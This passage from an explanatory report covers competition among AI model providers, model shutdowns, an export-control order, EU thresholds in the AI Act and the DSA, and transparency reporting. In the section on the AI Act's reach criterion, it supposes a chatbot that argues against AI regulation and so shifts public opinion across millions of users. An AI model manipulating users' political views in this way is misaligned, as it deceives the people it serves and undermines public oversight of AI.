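There are similar cases outside coding. Shipper reports that OpenAI's new office suite is meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. At the same event, OpenAI previewed the Decisions API, a competitor to Jev, Typesafe's fast model for making simple judgements inside other software. Three weeks later, in OpenRouter's 10,000-token size band alone, two versions of Jev handled about 860 million requests in a week. The highest-ranked OpenAI model in that band, GPT-6 Luna, handled 267 million. Jev had evidently kept many customers,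 but these numbers don't include people who used the Decisions API directly.

A provider can also buy a supplier that its rivals use. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, Anthropic acquired Stainless in May 2026 and said it would close the company's hosted service. OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare used Stainless's software to generate their development kits. Their APIs would keep working, but they would need another way to maintain the kits.

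### Shutdowns and the export-control order

Providers retire old API models regularly. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. The notice that it and OpenAI have given has varied a great deal:

| Model | Announced | Shut down | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early Codex models | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
| OpenAI's original GPT-3 models | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 6 months |
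| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 6 months |

After researchers complained about the withdrawal of the Codex models, OpenAI kept the models available to them through a special programme. Commercial developers had three days to change models. Sixty days' notice is enough for a furniture retailer to run 500 test questions on a replacement, but a hospital that must validate every change might need longer.

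When a provider shuts down a model, the remaining customers must choose another, so rivals should have a good chance to win them. Providers reduce the risk of losing them by naming a successor, as OpenAI did when it recommended GPT-4.1 to users of GPT-4.5. Switching to the successor may require little more than a new model name. The OpenRouter evidence that Claude users moved mostly to newer Claude models fits this pattern. An analyst could measure loyalty by counting how many accounts that used a retired model were still with the same provider three months later, but only the providers have those records.

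Customers are less likely to lose access to an open-weight model, because if one host stops serving it, another can continue, or they can run it themselves. Once a closed model's maker withdraws it everywhere, no one else can legally offer it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Few finished products could have depended on models that were only days old, and builders could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's.

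The usual indicators are too coarse to show how many did either. A firm that paid Anthropic anything in June still counts as a customer in Ramp's index, and Anthropic's revenue for the quarter more than doubled. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was gaining ground in Ramp's data and that Fable 5 had won less business than expected. But Mowshowitz offers other reasons for Anthropic's weaker summer, including Fable's data-retention terms, customers' dislike of some other Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

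The order also exposed a risk that a firm can't remove by using both OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are American companies under the same government. To protect itself against a similar order covering both, the firm would need a tested alternative from another country or an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Cheap models and expensive ones

One reading of this evidence is that providers compete fiercely. A given level of capability gets much cheaper every year, new makers keep appearing, and leaders lose their position within months. Menlo estimates that open-weight models' share of companies' use rose from 11% to 19% in a year. Even the most expensive models face some pressure. For example, seven weeks after DevDay, OpenAI cut Astra's price by a fifth.

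The other reading is that companies increasingly depend on a few suppliers. According to the same Menlo report, the leading model makers' share of spending on AI in use grew from 50% to 69%. Some customers also have limited control over their large bills. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, a consultant says a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

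A translation service that is satisfied with last year's quality can choose among dozens of cheap models, but a company selling a coding agent has to offer something close to the best and may have only two or three suppliers. An average price or share for the whole market combines these two kinds of customers.

Large spenders can still resist providers' market power. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest users in Ramp's data fell after July, and Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter. By October, the heaviest users were spending more than they had in July. Customers who cut back may have been looking for cheaper models, waiting for better ones, or on holiday.

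### What competition authorities concluded

In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to revenue or equity, some say in their partners' decisions, and commitments from those partners to spend much of the invested money on the cloud companies' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers, limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

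In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority said it had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology firms, and was concerned that these deals could entrench the firms' positions. But it later found no grounds to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

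The CMA found clearer problems in cloud computing. In July 2025 its inquiry group reported that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The group recommended that the CMA consider special rules for both companies. On OpenRouter, by contrast, new models can take most of the traffic within months, which suggests that a firm may find it easier to change its model than the cloud provider that runs it.

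In 2024 the European Commission also decided that Microsoft hadn't taken control of OpenAI. In a policy paper that September, it described generative AI as a fast-moving market but listed chips, data, cloud capacity and expertise as barriers to entry. In November 2025 it began investigating whether AWS and Azure should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets extra obligations for the largest platforms. A month later it opened a case about Meta, which had changed WhatsApp's terms to keep out rival AI assistants. Market shares for models would not reveal that problem in advance, because Meta's hold over WhatsApp's users comes from messaging.

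*Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Covington, 2025) notes that the Trump administration kept the guidelines, but describes it as unclear whether officials would use the guidelines' more ambitious theories. None of the episodes with Windsurf, the coding tools or the retired models involved a merger. To challenge one of them, authorities would have to rely on the law against abuse of a dominant position, or monopolisation in the United States, and show that the provider had market power.

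## Adoption figures in law and public disclosure

The US merger guidelines attach a legal presumption to market shares, and two EU laws similarly attach legal consequences to user counts. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10,000 business users for a model. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, sets one of 45 million monthly users for a service. Outsiders see most other adoption figures only when a provider chooses to publish them or has to disclose them to investors.

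### The AI Act's 10,000 business users

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models could do large-scale harm across the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

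Under the EU AI Act, a model's reach counts only when the Commission decides whether to classify it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's autonomy, benchmark results and number of registered end-users. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU.

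The two presumptions have different effects. A company whose model passes the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the duties apply unless it can show that its model is an exception. A company whose model passes 10,000 business users does not have to notify the Commission. This presumption settles only one of the listed criteria, and the Commission must still weigh the others before it decides.

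The largest frontier models almost certainly pass the computing test, so the reach criterion matters most for weaker models that many people use. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain why a regulator might care about those models in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Their outside study for the Commission's research service doesn't represent the Commission's position. A chatbot that argued against AI regulation whenever someone asked about it might sway few people in any one week, but over millions of users it could shift public opinion. They consider such risks less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but "almost certainly" present already. They base this on how widely people use the models and do not measure any change in opinion.

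The threshold is low for a large provider. OpenAI cited 4 million developers in 2025. That total was worldwide and cumulative, and it probably included many hobbyists, but OpenAI would fall short only if fewer than one in 400 of those developers represented a separate EU business. But the count applies to each model separately, so a little-used model could still be below the threshold.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. None of these alters the reach criterion.

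### Who is a registered business user?

The AI Act has no definition of a registered business user, although the July amendments added definitions of small and mid-sized companies, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. If the furniture retailer is based in the EU, its status could depend on how it gets the model:

| What the retailer does | Is it a registered business user of the model? |
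|---|---|
| Calls the model every day from its own account with the provider | Yes, on any reading |
| Opened an account once and never used it | Yes, if registering is enough |
| Buys the model through AWS | Yes, if registering with a reseller counts |
| Downloads an open-weight model without an account | Probably not, however much it uses the model |

The words "made available" are also ambiguous. Every business with an AWS account can, in principle, turn on any model in Amazon's catalogue. If that is enough, a model could pass 10,000 business users on the day AWS lists it, before anyone has sent it a request. If the Commission requires actual use, the model might take months to reach that number, or never reach it.

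The Digital Markets Act has a similar number with a clearer rule. One of its tests for the largest platforms requires 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. It defines business users as those who use the platform in the course of supplying goods or services to end users. Under that definition, the retailer would be a business user because of its support assistant, while a firm that used the model only for its own bookkeeping might not be. But the AI Act refers to "registered" rather than "active" business users, and it doesn't refer to the Digital Markets Act's method.

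Even with a clear definition, perhaps no single company knows the total. Suppose 6,000 EU firms have accounts with a model's maker, 7,000 use the model through AWS, and 3,000 of these firms do both. The model has 10,000 business users, exactly enough for the presumption, but adding the two companies' counts gives 13,000. Someone has to compare the customer lists to find the firms counted twice.

The AI Act gives the public no right to see these counts. The Commission can demand information from providers and fine those that refuse, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that need attention. The Commission must publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, but the list need not include their user numbers.

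### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders more. Search engines must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU at least every six months, and those with 45 million or more can be placed in the strictest tier, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search feature:

| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
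|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

ChatGPT was far above the threshold by September 2025, but the Commission took most of another year to act. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had to judge language models case by case, GDN Online reported. ChatGPT answers some questions by searching the web and others from the model alone, so the Commission first had to decide whether it counted as a search engine under the law. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave it until January 2027 to comply,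 according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The published count leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU audience. They add that the Commission does not appear to have separated search from chat in its decision, and that OpenAI may also have to assess risks from the chat function, as a system related to search. A count of search users alone could therefore lead to duties that cover much of the product.

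The figure can also rise without any new users. ChatGPT can search without being asked, so if OpenAI made it search more often, more existing users would be counted. OpenAI warns readers to use the number only for DSA compliance, but it still gives a rough minimum for ChatGPT's monthly audience in the EU, since everyone counted used the product. Dividing it by the 1.2 billion users OpenAI cites worldwide would not give Europe's share, because that number is weekly and may include other products. The EU figure also excludes people who reach OpenAI's models through another company, such as the furniture retailer's customers.

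From January, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and publish a library of the advertisements it shows. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study risks to the public, and other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to ChatGPT's publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that is using its access as an approved researcher to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A researcher could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT cites particular publishers. A request for the number of developers on its API would have a much weaker basis, because the designation covers a search engine and the data must help to study that search engine's risks.

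### What companies disclose without being asked by law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they make public. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six, including Anthropic. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, then settled their differences and let the companies respond.

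Five indicators cover usage data: which sales channels the company has data for, how much people use the model, what they use it for, where they are, and how long the company keeps their data. Seven more cover impact, including monthly users of the company's main products, the split between consumers and businesses, and the largest government contracts.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) |
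|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| Writer | 72 | 5 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI and Google each scored two of the 12 points for use and impact. Anthropic scored five, partly for its studies of how people use Claude.

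A company can score well on the index without publishing usage figures. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, yet Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for usage data. Under the index's rules, a company can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks some information and naming who holds it. IBM and Writer both disclosed that they lacked data from the firms that run their models. These disclosures are useful, but they don't show how much the models are used.

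In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers made the test harder and added four companies that scored poorly. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and without the added companies the average would have been 49. The fall in cooperation is clearer evidence, as 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025.

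The scores are also dated. They cover the companies' main models as of May 2025, and OpenAI has since released its Signals data on personal ChatGPT accounts, which might earn it another point.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers take on some of a model's risks and so ask more questions about it. A large buyer can make disclosure a condition of the contract, though what it learns may stay confidential.

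### Figures for investors

Companies listed on a US exchange must report every quarter. Their auditors don't normally examine counts of users or developers, but since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission has told companies to define such measures, explain how they calculate them and disclose important changes in method. Anthropic's formula for its run rate is an example of such an explanation, which keynotes rarely give for their figures.

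These duties give companies a reason to correct mistakes but don't prevent them. In 2022, Twitter told investors that it had overstated its daily users for three years, by up to 1.9 million, because it had counted several linked accounts as active when a person used only one.

Securities law requires companies to disclose information that is material, meaning it could affect an investor's decision. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that governments, researchers and campaigners need different information because they make different decisions. The number of teenagers who use an assistant for medical advice might matter a great deal to a health ministry but very little to a shareholder. A company with many businesses can also report AI revenue inside a broader total, as Amazon does with Anthropic's payments to AWS.

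A private company has no duty to file quarterly accounts, although US law forbids any company to deceive the people who buy its shares. Once a provider lists its shares, a journalist can check whether the figures it announced at conferences also appear in its filings. If a developer count is missing from the filings, the company may have decided that it was immaterial, or its lawyers may have been unwilling to defend how it was defined.

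### Proposals for standard reporting

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Companies that give many EU users access to a model | Monthly users of each model | The EU's enforcement authority |
| Wan and colleagues' usage indicators | Makers of major models | Amount, purpose and location of use | Everyone |
| Partnership on AI's draft recommendations | Companies affected by AI | Material risks, impacts and opportunities | Mainly investors |

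The draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, was open for comment in September. Wallace works there and Allison-Hope consults for it, so their article is partly an argument for their own project. They want companies to use the same categories and methods every year and publish on a regular schedule, as they do for financial reports.

Röttger and colleagues propose the most detailed plan. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, so someone who only reads an AI-written article doesn't count. They reject downloads, GitHub stars and search volume as substitutes. They also reject surveys, because people often don't know which version of a model they are using. Each month, a company would report three numbers for every model it offers: registered users of its apps, internet addresses of people who use an app without registering, and API users. The authority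 would add up the numbers for each model across all companies.

Counting only API users would miss most of the people involved, since the furniture retailer is one API user however many customers it serves. Under the plan, app operators would therefore be asked to report their users too. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users to cover hundreds of companies, which could be an underestimate. The retailer's assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, so the retailer might have to report, as might any EU shop or bank with a similarly busy chatbot. A higher threshold would exempt them but miss more people.

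Monthly counts could be trade secrets because they would help rivals see whether a new model or a price cut had worked. Regulators could keep the detailed figures confidential and publish rounded totals some months later, but journalists would be unable to check those totals. Companies also have other reasons for not disclosing. One told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to write a report. Another said that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the top three scorers all sell to businesses.

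Companies would have to match their users' identities to count a person only once across several companies. Röttger and colleagues avoid this by adding up separate counts and accepting some double counting, which they expect to be negligible, though nobody outside the companies has the data to test that. Companies can count requests without reading them, so customers with zero data retention could be included. Detailed breakdowns carry more privacy risk, since a table of health-related use in a small country might identify a single hospital. The publisher could leave out groups below a minimum size.

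A model's monthly user count depends heavily on how many requests make someone a user. Suppose 8 million people send a model one request in a month, 3 million send two to ten, and 1 million send more than ten. The model has 12 million users if the minimum is one request, 4 million if it is two, and 1 million if it is eleven. Röttger and colleagues want a minimum above one but low enough to include casual users.

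A company could also stay below a user threshold by splitting its users between versions. If extra duties began at 5 million users, a company whose model had 9 million could release two versions and assign 4.5 million users to each. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within months of each other for ordinary commercial reasons, so an authority would need a rule for when to count versions together.

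Providers have reasons to report high numbers to developers and investors and low ones to regulators. Requiring the same definition for all of these audiences would discourage both distortions, because a company that inflated its user count to attract developers would also move closer to the legal threshold.
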